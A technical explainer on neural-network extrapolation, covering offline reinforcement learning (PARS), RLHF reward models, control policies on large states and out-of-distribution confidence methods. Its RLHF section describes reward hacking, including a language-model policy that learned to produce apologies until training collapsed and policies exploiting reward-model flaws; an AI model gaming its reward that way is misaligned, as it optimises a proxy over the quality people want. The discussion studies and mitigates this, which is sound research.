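An offline agent cannot learn the true value of actions beyond its data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* therefore proposes PARS, which is designed to make the Q-function level off or fall outside the data. PARS mainly targets actions outside the convex hull of the dataset actions, where the network extrapolates. It leaves the network to interpolate between known actions.

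The first part of PARS multiplies every reward by a constant, such as 100, and uses a network with layer normalisation. Scaling the rewards doesn't change which actions are best, but to fit the larger targets accurately, the network has to distinguish more finely between similar inputs. This reduces K between actions inside and outside the data. The network's outputs start near zero and rise during training to match positive targets. With a smaller K, training raises the Q-values of actions in the data while those of actions outside it stay closer to zero.

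The researchers illustrate this with a cone whose height is proportional to the distance from its centre, training only on points within a radius of 0.5. Without normalisation, the estimates rose steeply outside the data. With normalisation, the estimates were still higher outside than inside until the researchers multiplied the heights by 100. The real cone keeps rising beyond the data, so the lower estimates are cautious but inaccurate.

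Reward scaling works best when Q-values are positive. If they are negative, an unfamiliar action whose estimate stays near zero looks better than familiar ones. In that case, the researchers suggest adjusting the rewards to make them positive overall.

The second part of PARS penalises impossible actions. It samples actions at least 100 or 1,000 times beyond the allowed limits and trains the network to give them the lowest possible Q-value, which is the discounted total from receiving the minimum reward at every step. If that reward is −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the value is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. The output of a normalised network levels off at such distances, so the penalty in effect lowers the level it settles at. The wide gap between allowed and penalised actions protects estimates within the allowed range, and scores fell when the researchers moved the penalised actions too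 close to that range.

PARS extends TD3+BC, a simple offline method that keeps the policy near the dataset actions. For each group of tasks, the table compares the average scores of PARS and TD3+BC with the best average among the ten earlier methods.

| Tasks | TD3+BC | Best earlier method | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 maze tasks | 20.5 | 60.6 | 81.6 |
| 8 robot-hand tasks | 64.7 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
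| 12 locomotion tasks | 58.2 | 76.3 | 77.3 |

PARS improved on earlier methods mostly in the mazes. On the two datasets for the largest maze, it scored 66.4 and 51.4, while the best earlier scores were 22.4 and 14.2. After 300,000 steps of further practice, it averaged 95.2 across all the mazes, compared with 78.4 for Ball and colleagues' method.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of extrapolation, because PARS also combines 4 or 10 Q-networks and tunes several settings. A more informative test added the two parts of PARS to IQL, which never evaluates actions outside the data during training. In one of the largest-maze tasks, reward scaling with layer normalisation raised IQL's score from 13.3 to 36.6, and adding the penalty raised it only to 37.3. The penalty therefore seems to help mainly when training evaluates actions outside the data. Reward scaling probably also improves the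 Q-values of actions within the data, as the researchers suggest.

### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. Here too, a policy maximises a learned estimate, and it may do so by producing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

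The reward model is usually a transformer with a single linear layer on top. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as w · h, where h is the transformer's final vector for the response and w is the vector of learned weights. If the transformer normalises h, the score has a limit of the kind that Ball and colleagues derived, but again the limit does not determine which response ranks highest.

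Text cannot be scaled up indefinitely along a ray, so the theorems about large inputs do not apply. However, a reward model's final linear layer computes w · h, where w is its weight vector and h is the representation of the text, and this score rises steadily as h turns towards w. The layer therefore cannot score a moderate amount of a feature, such as politeness, above both smaller and larger amounts unless earlier layers represent an excess of it as a separate feature. Much of the theory ignores those earlier layers. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that previous work typically assumed rewards that are linear in fixed, known features.

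*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training the language model also changes which responses it produces, and so where the reward model has to extrapolate. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this shift can keep standard RLHF from finding the best policy even with unlimited training data.

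The usual symptom is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality of responses first improves and then declines. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for this curve from earlier work by Gao and colleagues:

true reward = d₀ + d₁√D − d₂D

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from their starting values. The constants depend on the reward model and change predictably with its size. If d₁ and d₂ are positive, quality peaks when √D = d₁/(2d₂). In such experiments, a stronger reward model usually stands in for human judgement.

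The curve alone does not show that linear extrapolation causes over-optimisation, because over-optimisation can also happen without a linear reward layer. Both this paper and the review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) report the same pattern in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Unfamiliar responses and wrong preferences

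Reward models become less reliable on unfamiliar responses. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a response supported if a model of the reward data gives every token in it a nonzero probability. They paired responses produced during RLHF with responses from the initial model, and checked whether the reward model agreed with a stronger one about which was better. It agreed on 75.9% of supported pairs but only 58.1% of unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

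Their remedy resembles the penalty in PARS, since it assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens. But accuracy close to chance means that the reward model overrates some unfamiliar responses and underrates others. A maximiser will pick the overrated ones, whether or not the score follows a straight line.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found across four language models and 15 datasets that responses that exploit the reward model are outliers in its internal feature space. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales deviations in each direction by the usual spread in that direction. Ordinary responses from the trained policy stayed close to those of the initial model.

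That result fits with a policy pushing features beyond their normal range, but it comes from a reward model built to filter out information irrelevant to human preferences. The distance is also measured from the initial model's responses, which may not match the reward model's training data. Miao and colleagues themselves blame spurious features, such as length, that the reward model learned to associate with quality.

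Reward models also make mistakes on text that nobody has optimised to raise their scores. Liu and colleagues assembled 1,203 pairs of good and flawed answers. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to add one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its structure and almost exactly its length. Across the test pairs, eight reward models each preferred the good answer 68% to 84% of the time. When the flaw was a missing caveat, one model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time.

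They then corrected the models by editing w. For each type of flaw, they took the pairs that fooled a model and averaged the change in h from the good answer to the flawed one. The flawed answer scored higher in every such pair, so w must reward movement in this average direction. They subtracted between 1.1 and 2.5 times the component of w along this direction, depending on the model. This raised the preference for good answers by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted types of flaw. The repair is possible because the last layer is linear, but the underlying error is a wrong preference that already affects ordinary answers.

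*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simple case in which optimisation made such an error worse. A reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the policy learned to exploit this, producing apologies until training collapsed. Extrapolation may have made the problem worse, but the reward model's tendency to score apologies highly came from its training.

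Limiting the reward can help even if it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the score of a reference response from each score and applies a sigmoid, which maps the result to between 0 and 1. With one reference response per prompt, this preserves the ranking of responses to that prompt. But raising a score from 5 to 10 points above the reference increases the reward only from 0.993 to 0.99995, so the policy gains little by raising the score further. The penalty for moving away from the initial model can then outweigh that gain.

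In the main experiment, a policy trained on raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons with the initial model, after a correction for length. Using the sigmoid raised this to 70.8%. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average gave 0%, perhaps because that limit can rise with the scores. A fixed ceiling reduced the problem.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to its effect on the value network, which estimates future reward during training and becomes unstable when rewards are very large. In line with this, the sigmoid helped less with GRPO, a training method without a value network.

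## What happens when the network itself outputs the action?

Far along a ray, a ReLU policy that chooses from a list of actions usually keeps choosing the same one. When a policy outputs a number instead, that number usually reaches its upper or lower limit, if it has one. Whether this causes harm depends on the controlled system, because each action changes the state the policy receives next.

### One option, with near certainty

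A policy with discrete actions is a classifier whose classes are actions, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to it. Along almost every ray, the probability of the action that scores highest in the bias-free network tends to 1.

Suppose a server must choose which of two queues to serve. The queues have lengths q₁ and q₂, and the network scores queue 1 as q₁ and queue 2 as 0.5q₂ + 3. The table shows what the policy does when both queues are equally long.

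| Length of each queue | Score for queue 1 | Score for queue 2 | Chance of serving queue 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 88% |
| 20 | 20 | 13 | 99.9% |

When the queues are short, the bias of 3 tips the choice towards queue 2. When they are long, it hardly matters.

The queue lengths won't stay on this ray. If the server clears queue 1 faster than jobs arrive there, that queue shrinks while queue 2 grows, until queue 2 is about twice as long and the scores are nearly equal. From then on the server switches between the queues. The theorem doesn't cover such ties, but a policy's own actions can drive the state towards one. Near certainty along a ray also doesn't mean the policy is bad, since serving by weighted queue length is a reasonable rule.

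### Numbers that run to a limit

If the network outputs a continuous action with no limit on its size, each component of the action eventually grows linearly with distance. Most policies squash the output with tanh or clip it. Since tanh(3) is already 0.995, any component with a nonzero slope ends up at its limit. In the bus system of Zhang and colleagues, an action a between −1 and 1 holds a bus at its stop for 30(a + 1) seconds, so a policy at its limit would hold every bus for a full minute or not at all.

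Extreme actions do not prove that a policy is far from its training data. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how often action components exceeded 95% of their limit during ordinary operation in nine simulated robot tasks. For a humanoid in a U-shaped maze, the share was 0.7% with one training method and 92.3% with another. Maximising a learned Q-function also favours extreme actions, even in familiar states.

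Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that is more useful close to the data. If a smooth policy's slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, then at distance d its action differs from its tangent line by at most Ld²/2. For L = 0.1, this is 0.05 at d = 1 and 5 at d = 10, which is too large to constrain an action between −1 and 1. ReLU networks violate the smoothness condition at every kink, though L is zero inside a single region. The bound also compares the policy only with the tangent line, which may give the wrong action.

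### A controller that works only near its data

Let x be how far some quantity is from its target, and suppose that the next value is

x′ = 1.2x + u

Without control (u = 0), x grows by 20% per step. A policy trained on states up to x = 1 has learned u = −0.7x in that range and follows u = −0.6 − 0.1x beyond it. A ReLU network can compute this policy as −0.7x + 0.6 ReLU(x − 1).

Up to x = 1, the next state is 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. Above 1, the next state is 1.1x − 0.6. A state of exactly 6 stays at 6, and for any other state above 1, the distance from 6 grows by 10% per step.

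| Step | Starting at 5 | Starting at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 4.39 | 7.61 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 8.59 |
| 15 | 1.82 | 10.18 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 12.73 |

States below 6 return to the target, and states above 6 diverge. The policy pushes in the right direction throughout, and at x = 7 it pushes harder (−1.3) than anywhere in its training range, but the push grows too slowly with x. Large states shrink only if 1.2 + k lies between −1 and 1, where k is the policy's outer slope, so k must lie between −2.2 and −0.2. The bias-free network gives k = −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, which is outside this range, so we can predict the divergence without simulating it. The prediction also requires the 1.2, which is a property of the system rather than the network.

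If u cannot go below −1, the point of no return moves from 6 to 5. The policy reaches that limit at x = 4, and from there the next state is 1.2x − 1. Above 5, the state grows by more than 1 per step before any correction, so the actuator limit would make any policy fail there.

By the same arithmetic, a policy with bounded output, such as one with layer normalisation on every path from input to output, cannot stabilise this system from arbitrarily far away, though a linear policy with a steep enough slope can. In a system that settles by itself, such as x′ = 0.9x + u with u between −1 and 1, no policy can keep the state far beyond 10.

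With several state variables, checking each outer region separately is not enough, because the state of a controlled system can leave one outer region for another, whereas a ray stays in its outer region once it gets there. Suppose that in one region the next state after (x, y) is (2y, 0), and in another it is (0, 2x). Either rule alone brings every state to zero within two steps. But if (1, 0) lies in the second region and (0, 2) in the first, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2) to (4, 0), and doubles in size at every step.

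### Where the regions form in trained policies

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found little tendency for training to pack linear regions densely around the states a policy visits, for fine control, and leave large, coarse regions elsewhere. They trained ReLU policies of 18 shapes, with 32 to 192 units, on four simulated locomotion tasks, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm. They joined successive states with straight segments and counted every region boundary the segments crossed.

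Along the path the finished policy takes, the number of crossings rose by only about 50% during training. Along the path the policy took at each stage of training, the density of crossings fell because the paths lengthened faster than they gained crossings. The researchers conclude that training mostly fine-tunes a policy's existing pieces and adds little complexity.

Paths produced by random actions are better evidence about unfamiliar states. Along these paths, the finished policies had about as many crossings per unit of distance as along their own paths, so the final straight stretch need not begin where the familiar states end. But the count doesn't measure how sharp each kink is, and a policy with many slight kinks can still be nearly straight. Cohan and colleagues also counted crossings along infinite lines through the origin. These totals changed little during training, but they don't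 show where the last kink lies.

The pattern depends partly on how the policy is trained. A different reinforcement learning algorithm led to similar densities by the end of training. Networks trained to imitate finished policies had fewer boundary crossings and did not show the gradual rise.

Input normalisation also matters. Cohan and colleagues follow the common practice of rescaling observations with running averages. The policy remains piecewise linear once those averages are fixed, as with batch normalisation. Some implementations also clip the rescaled values, which keeps the network's input within the clipping limits however extreme the observation is.

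### Certifying stability inside a bounded set

Control theorists use the same regions to prove that a controller is stable. Their main tool is the Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and always decreasing as the system runs. In the example above, |x| works for every state below 6. A check over −5 to 5 would pass without detecting that the system runs away when it starts at 7.

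Many ReLU controllers imitate model predictive control, which plans the best actions for the next several steps, carries out the first, and plans again. For a linear system with quadratic costs and linear constraints, the resulting rule is piecewise linear, but it can have too many regions to store. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) gives conditions under which a ReLU network can safely replace this rule. If the network's largest error is below a threshold, the state converges to a small neighbourhood of the target. If the error also changes slowly enough near the target, the state converges to the target itself.

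They compute both quantities exactly with mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be 0 or 1 and can record whether a unit is on. The allowed states form a bounded set. The test is also conservative, so a network that fails it may still behave well.

The example shows why the bound on the states matters. Suppose the network imitates the rule u = −0.7x, which halves every state. The network's error is zero up to x = 1 and 0.6(x − 1) beyond, so the largest error depends on how large x can get. The next state is half the current one plus the error, so the state shrinks only while the error is less than 0.5x, which requires x < 6.

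*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (Li and You, 2026) also lets the permitted error grow with the state. Li and You derive how wide and deep a network must be for some choice of weights to meet the requirements, whereas earlier methods checked a network after training. They show that with a uniform error of at most δ, the state ends up in a set whose size is proportional to δ, where earlier analysis gave √δ. When the final set must be very small, letting the permitted error grow with distance from the target reduces the network size that their proof requires. The guarantee covers only starting points inside a bounded set that the controlled state never leaves, and it doesn't show that training will find suitable weights.

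Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis*, search for the controller and the Lyapunov function together. Tropical geometry replaces addition with taking the maximum, and multiplication with ordinary addition. In this arithmetic, every output of a ReLU network is the difference between two maxima of linear functions. The policy in the example needs only one maximum:

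u = max(−0.7x, −0.6 − 0.1x)

The candidate Lyapunov function is also piecewise linear, with constraints intended to make it zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The method then only has to check that the function keeps falling over time. Within each region the function has a constant slope, so its rate of change is piecewise linear and an optimiser can find its exact maximum. If the maximum is negative in every region, the check succeeds. Otherwise the method adjusts the slopes and, if that fails, adds more linear pieces.

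For an inverted pendulum with two state variables, the method found a controller and a certificate in 13 seconds. Finding a certificate for an epidemic model took 14 seconds with six variables and 3,996 seconds with ten. Each certificate applies only within a box, such as −1 to 1 for each pendulum variable. Even inside the box, a decreasing Lyapunov function guarantees stability only for starting points from which the state cannot leave the box.

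The geometry allows the same check in outer regions, but the model of the system may not be accurate there. Wayment and colleagues replace the true equations with a ReLU network fitted to 20,000 points from the same box. Gravity's pull on a real pendulum varies with the sine of its angle, but a ReLU model eventually continues that curve as a straight line, so a certificate for all states would hold for the model and not for the pendulum. The model can also be wrong inside the box. Before the researchers built the correct behaviour near the target into their epidemic models, the fitted networks were often not stable there, although the true system was.

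### Tests with very large states

Kang and colleagues, who studied drift towards the optimal constant solution (OCS), tested only one-step decisions and left imitation learning, Q-learning and policy gradients to future research. There is little later evidence. The direct test would be to move a fixed policy's input steadily away from the training data and record its actions, but none of the studies below does this.

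The closest experiment is the bus study by Zhang and colleagues, who trained each type of policy ten times. Some versions used a set of changes intended to stabilise training, such as rescaling rewards. The table shows median returns in thousands, and values closer to zero are better.

| Demand | ReLU, original training | ReLU, stabilised training | Tanh, stabilised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −861 | −770 | −786 |
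| 5 times | −939 | −827 | −897 |
| 10 times | −1,134 | −919 | −986 |
| 20 times | −1,267 | −1,076 | −1,087 |
| 50 times | −1,416 | −1,314 | −1,239 |

Changing the training usually mattered more than switching between ReLU and tanh units. Tanh policies did better than ReLU policies only at the highest demand. This comparison is a weak test of the geometric prediction, because the final squashing function bounds the actions of both types. It is also unclear how much of the drop in returns comes from bad decisions and how much is unavoidable with more passengers. In a check at normal demand, a strong policy's actions never hit their limits. Repeating this check at fifty times normal demand would have tested the prediction directly.

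Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller test that is closer to moving along a ray. They trained policies to bring a point mass to rest at a target, then started it farther away. At 5 times the training distance, the median cost ranged from 10,000 to 138,000 across four configurations. At 50 times, it ranged only from 9.4 million to 11.9 million. We would expect such similar medians if every policy were pushing at its limit, but each median comes from only three training runs, and the results do not include the actions.

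Queues offer another case, because their lengths have no upper limit. In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023) trained PPO agents to choose which queue to serve in a system that was never reset. The queues kept growing. In a simple network of two queues, about 40% of the agent's choices served an empty queue while jobs waited in the other.

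The researchers blame this partly on extrapolation, since a network that has seen queues of length 10 may later face queues of length 10,000. Taking logarithms compresses these lengths to about 2.4 and 9.2, which helped considerably when combined with a training objective that rewards shorter queues more directly. Compression alone did not stabilise the agents, even when a sigmoid kept every input within fixed bounds, so large inputs were not the whole problem. The agents were also still learning, so the experiment doesn't show what a fixed policy would do.

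### Tests with unfamiliar states of ordinary size

Robot policies sometimes repeat behaviour from training when shown unfamiliar images. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 30 demonstrations to train a diffusion policy to grasp a cup with a robot arm. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and gradually refines them into a sequence of actions, guided by camera images. When they showed the policy pictures of a cat or a dog, it almost exactly replayed an action sequence from its training data.

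Across unfamiliar images, the policy tended to use the same one or two action sequences. The actions neither grew nor reached their limits. They also didn't settle on an average of the demonstrations, which the OCS for squared error would suggest. He and colleagues attribute the replay to memorisation, because the network is very large and the dataset very small. They expect much larger datasets might change this.

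In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested whether policies with discrete actions become less certain in unfamiliar situations. They used CoinRun, the video game in which Langosco and colleagues later moved the coin. They trained PPO policies on four levels each and kept the eight that reached the maximum score. On both familiar and new levels, they then measured entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many actions.

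If entropy is a good detector, a randomly chosen state from a new level should usually have higher entropy than one from a familiar level. For the trained policies, this happened between 52% and 76% of the time, where chance is 50%. Some trained policies were about as decisive on new levels as on familiar ones. Entropy worked better for policies that had received only one training update, at 71% to 78%. New levels can also contain many familiar-looking scenes, which limits how well any detector could do.

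A policy can also get stuck on one action without any large input. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) describes an earlier test on the Atari game Amidar, in which researchers removed one enemy from the starting position. The agent never left its starting point and kept trying to walk into a wall. The image was of ordinary magnitude and mostly familiar, even though the behaviour resembles the prediction for a distant ray. Once an agent walks into a wall, its position stops changing, so the next image closely resembles the last and the policy is likely to choose the same action again.

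## Can a network be made less confident far from its data?

Several methods provably make a classifier assign nearly equal probability to every class when an input is far enough from the training data. But these guarantees mostly apply to inputs of large magnitude and help little with unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

### Scores that fade with distance

A radial basis network scores class k by adding up terms that fade with distance from the training points xₗ:

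fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ|x − xₗ|²)

Far from every training point, all the scores are close to zero, so the softmax gives each of the K classes a confidence close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights α, and let A be the largest such total. Every confidence is then within ε of 1/K if

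r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, the confidence in every class lies between 9% and 11% once the distance r reaches 2.64. Raising A to 10,000 increases that distance only to 3.40. Hein and colleagues called it a "very important open problem" to find a similar result for a class of neural networks.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried keeping the ReLU network and changing its training. Their first method, confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise images z. It minimises

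average of −ln p_y(x) + λ · average of ln maxₖ pₖ(z)

Here pₖ is the network's confidence in class k, y is the correct class of the training image x, and λ is 1. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the second is lowest when the network is equally confident in every class.

Their second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), replaces each noise image with the worst case nearby:

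average of −ln p_y(x) + λ · average of max_u ln maxₖ pₖ(u)

The image u may differ from z by up to 0.3 in each pixel value. At every training step, an optimiser searches for the u that produces the highest confidence.

The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs from a hundred other classes.

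| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

CEDA removed the overconfidence on noise but not on slightly altered noise, while ACET removed it on both. Neither method made any real difference on CIFAR-100. Accuracy hardly fell. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.87% with ordinary training, 8.87% with CEDA and 8.44% with ACET.

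An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so its confidence still tends to 1 along almost every ray. In the earlier noise-scaling test, ACET raised the median factor more than fivefold, to 45, for the CIFAR-10 network. It raised the factor to 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digit network, a scale no real input would reach, and left it unchanged for the CIFAR-100 network. Changing the limit of the confidence requires a different architecture, such as one with layer normalisation, or a different way of calculating confidence.

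### Averaging over uncertain weights

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, although many others would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages predictions over it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that with two classes and a Gaussian distribution over the weights, this averaging limits confidence far from the data to a value below 1.

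They mostly use the Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the training loss. It can turn an existing network into a Bayesian one without retraining. Let m be the average score for one class over the other, and v the variance of that score. The averaged confidence is approximately

σ(|m| / √(1 + πv/8))

where σ is the sigmoid function. Past the last kink the score is a slope times the distance, so uncertainty about the slope also grows with distance. A slope of 2 ± 1 gives a score of 200 ± 100 at a distance of 100. Since m and √v both grow linearly, their ratio settles at a constant, and so does the confidence.

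The table shows this for m = 2t, where t is the distance. The last column adds a cubic term to the variance, for reasons given below.

| Distance t | Single network | v = t² | v = t² + 0.1t³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 96% | 90% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 96% | 72% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 96% | 53% |

Far from the data, each network in the average gives one class a probability near 1, so the average confidence approaches the share of networks that predict the majority class. This share need not approach 50%. A normally distributed slope with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 is positive 97.7% of the time, which the formula for the limit approximates as 96%.

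Making only the last layer's weights uncertain is enough to keep the limit below 1. For that case, Kristiadi and colleagues show that the limit is at most

σ(|μ| / √(πs/8))

where μ is the vector of average output weights and s is their variance in the direction where they are most certain. If the data fix the weights tightly in even one direction, s is small and the bound is close to 1.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested ten-class networks, which the theorems don't cover, on noise images multiplied by 2,000. Treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain reduced average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for a CIFAR-10 network, but only from 100.0% to 99.9% for a digit network. Treating the weights in every layer as uncertain reduced the digit network's confidence to 55.6%. A wider Gaussian over the weights would lower confidence further, but also on familiar inputs.

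### Scores that stop changing

Other common measures of uncertainty also level off. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove that four scores converge to fixed values as one input feature grows without limit and the others stay fixed. The scores are the highest confidence, the entropy, the variance between several networks' predictions, and the mutual information, which also measures how much those networks disagree. The result covers single ReLU classifiers, ensembles of separately trained ones, and dropout, which creates several predictions by switching off random units. It assumes that the matrix V has no zero entries in the outer region that the input finally enters.

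An ensemble of five networks, each of which becomes certain far from the training data, signals uncertainty there only in directions where its members disagree. If all five predict the same class, their average confidence tends to 100% and their disagreement vanishes. If three predict one class and two predict another, the average confidence tends to 60%.

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. The scores converge to a fixed value, so moving further from the data eventually stops adding to the evidence that an input is unfamiliar. This would not be a problem if they always converged to the value for an even split between the classes, which is the ideal, but the value depends on which class each network's slopes favour. In their two-dimensional examples, large open-ended areas of constant certainty appeared with a single network, dropout and an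 ordinary ensemble. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

### Kinks that never end

The Bayesian average stays too confident because a finite network runs out of kinks. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, add a random function made of infinitely many ReLUs, with kinks at regular intervals all the way out. The weights of these extra units average zero, so they leave the average score unchanged and only add variance. A unit with its kink at c adds variance in proportion to (t − c)² at distance t. Summing over all the kinks passed so far gives

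∫₀ᵗ (t − c)² dc = t³/3

The standard deviation now grows as t^1.5, faster than the average score, so the probability that the score is positive approaches 1/2. The variance therefore grows as t^3, which is the cubic term in the last column of the table. Theorem 4 extends the result to any number of classes K, with confidence tending to 1/K along every ray from the origin. The proof relies on an approximation like the one above and treats the network's output as linear in its weights.

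Close to the data the cubic term is tiny, so the guarantee has little effect there. To improve detection at ordinary distances, the researchers add similar random functions to the features in the hidden layers. They set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and measure the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. The extension reduced this share from 24.8% to 3.9% for digits, but only from 69.5% to 65.8% for CIFAR-100.

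### Certified low confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, build familiarity into the formula for confidence. They estimate two densities, q_in for the training images and q_out for a broad collection of other images, and calculate the confidence in class y as

(q_in(x) · p_y(x) + q_out(x)/K) / (q_in(x) + q_out(x))

Here p_y is the confidence of an ordinary ReLU network. Wherever q_out is much larger than q_in, the result is close to 1/K regardless of p_y. Both densities are sums of Gaussian bells, and training keeps every bell in q_out at least twice as wide as the widest in q_in. Far away, q_in therefore fades faster. Since p_y is at most 1, the confidence is at most

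(1/K) · (1 + (K − 1) · q_in(x)/q_out(x))

With ten classes and a single input variable, if q_in is a Gaussian of width 1 and q_out a Gaussian of width 2, both centred at zero, the upper bound on confidence is 16% at a distance of 3 and 10.4% at a distance of 4. Theorem 3.1 gives a sufficient distance for any number of Gaussians.

The formula also limits confidence throughout a neighbourhood of a given image. Meinke and Hein took 200 noise images for each of five datasets and searched the certified neighbourhoods for images that would receive more confidence than a typical real one. The search always succeeded against ordinary networks and succeeded at most 3.5% of the time against ACET. It never succeeded against their own method, as the proof guarantees.

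The certificate helps little in detecting unfamiliar photographs. Detection is commonly measured by the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image is scored as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, where 50% is chance. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar images and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was 80.2% for the certified method and 78.6% for an ordinary network. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its confidence evenly across classes on the same broad image collection but has no guarantee, reached 81.6%.

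Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, get a guarantee at infinity from the ReLU geometry itself. A second, smaller ReLU network computes a score g(x), and σ(g(x)) is the estimated probability that the input is familiar. The final confidence in class y is

σ(g(x)) · p_y(x) + (1 − σ(g(x)))/K

Training forces all of g's output weights to be negative. The last hidden units are never negative, so each one eventually either stays constant or grows linearly along a ray. If at least one grows, g falls without limit and the confidence tends to 1/K, whereas in an ordinary classifier the same linear growth causes overconfidence.

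Their method also certifies small neighbourhoods around real unfamiliar images, in which each pixel value may change by up to 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy was 94.99%, against 95.01% with ordinary training. Its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 98.3%, and provably at least 53.3% even if an adversary altered every house-number image within that limit. An earlier method, from *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), gave comparable guarantees but reached only about 87% accuracy when Meinke and colleagues retrained it. When a CIFAR-100 network trained with their method had to tell CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC without an adversary was 76.6%, slightly below the 77.7% of an uncertified network.

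### Detecting near and far shifts

Researchers often test detectors on OpenOOD, a benchmark that divides unfamiliar images into near and far. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near images as closer to the training classes in meaning or appearance. For CIFAR-10, the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists CIFAR-100 as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers and textures as far. "Far" thus refers to an image's content, and all these images have ordinary pixel values, so the benchmark does not test what happens along a ray.

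*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector built on a model that links images and text. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Shift | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO (other object classes) | Near | 84.2% | 60.9% |
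| ImageNet | Textures | Far | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Far | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Far | 100.0% | 0.0% |

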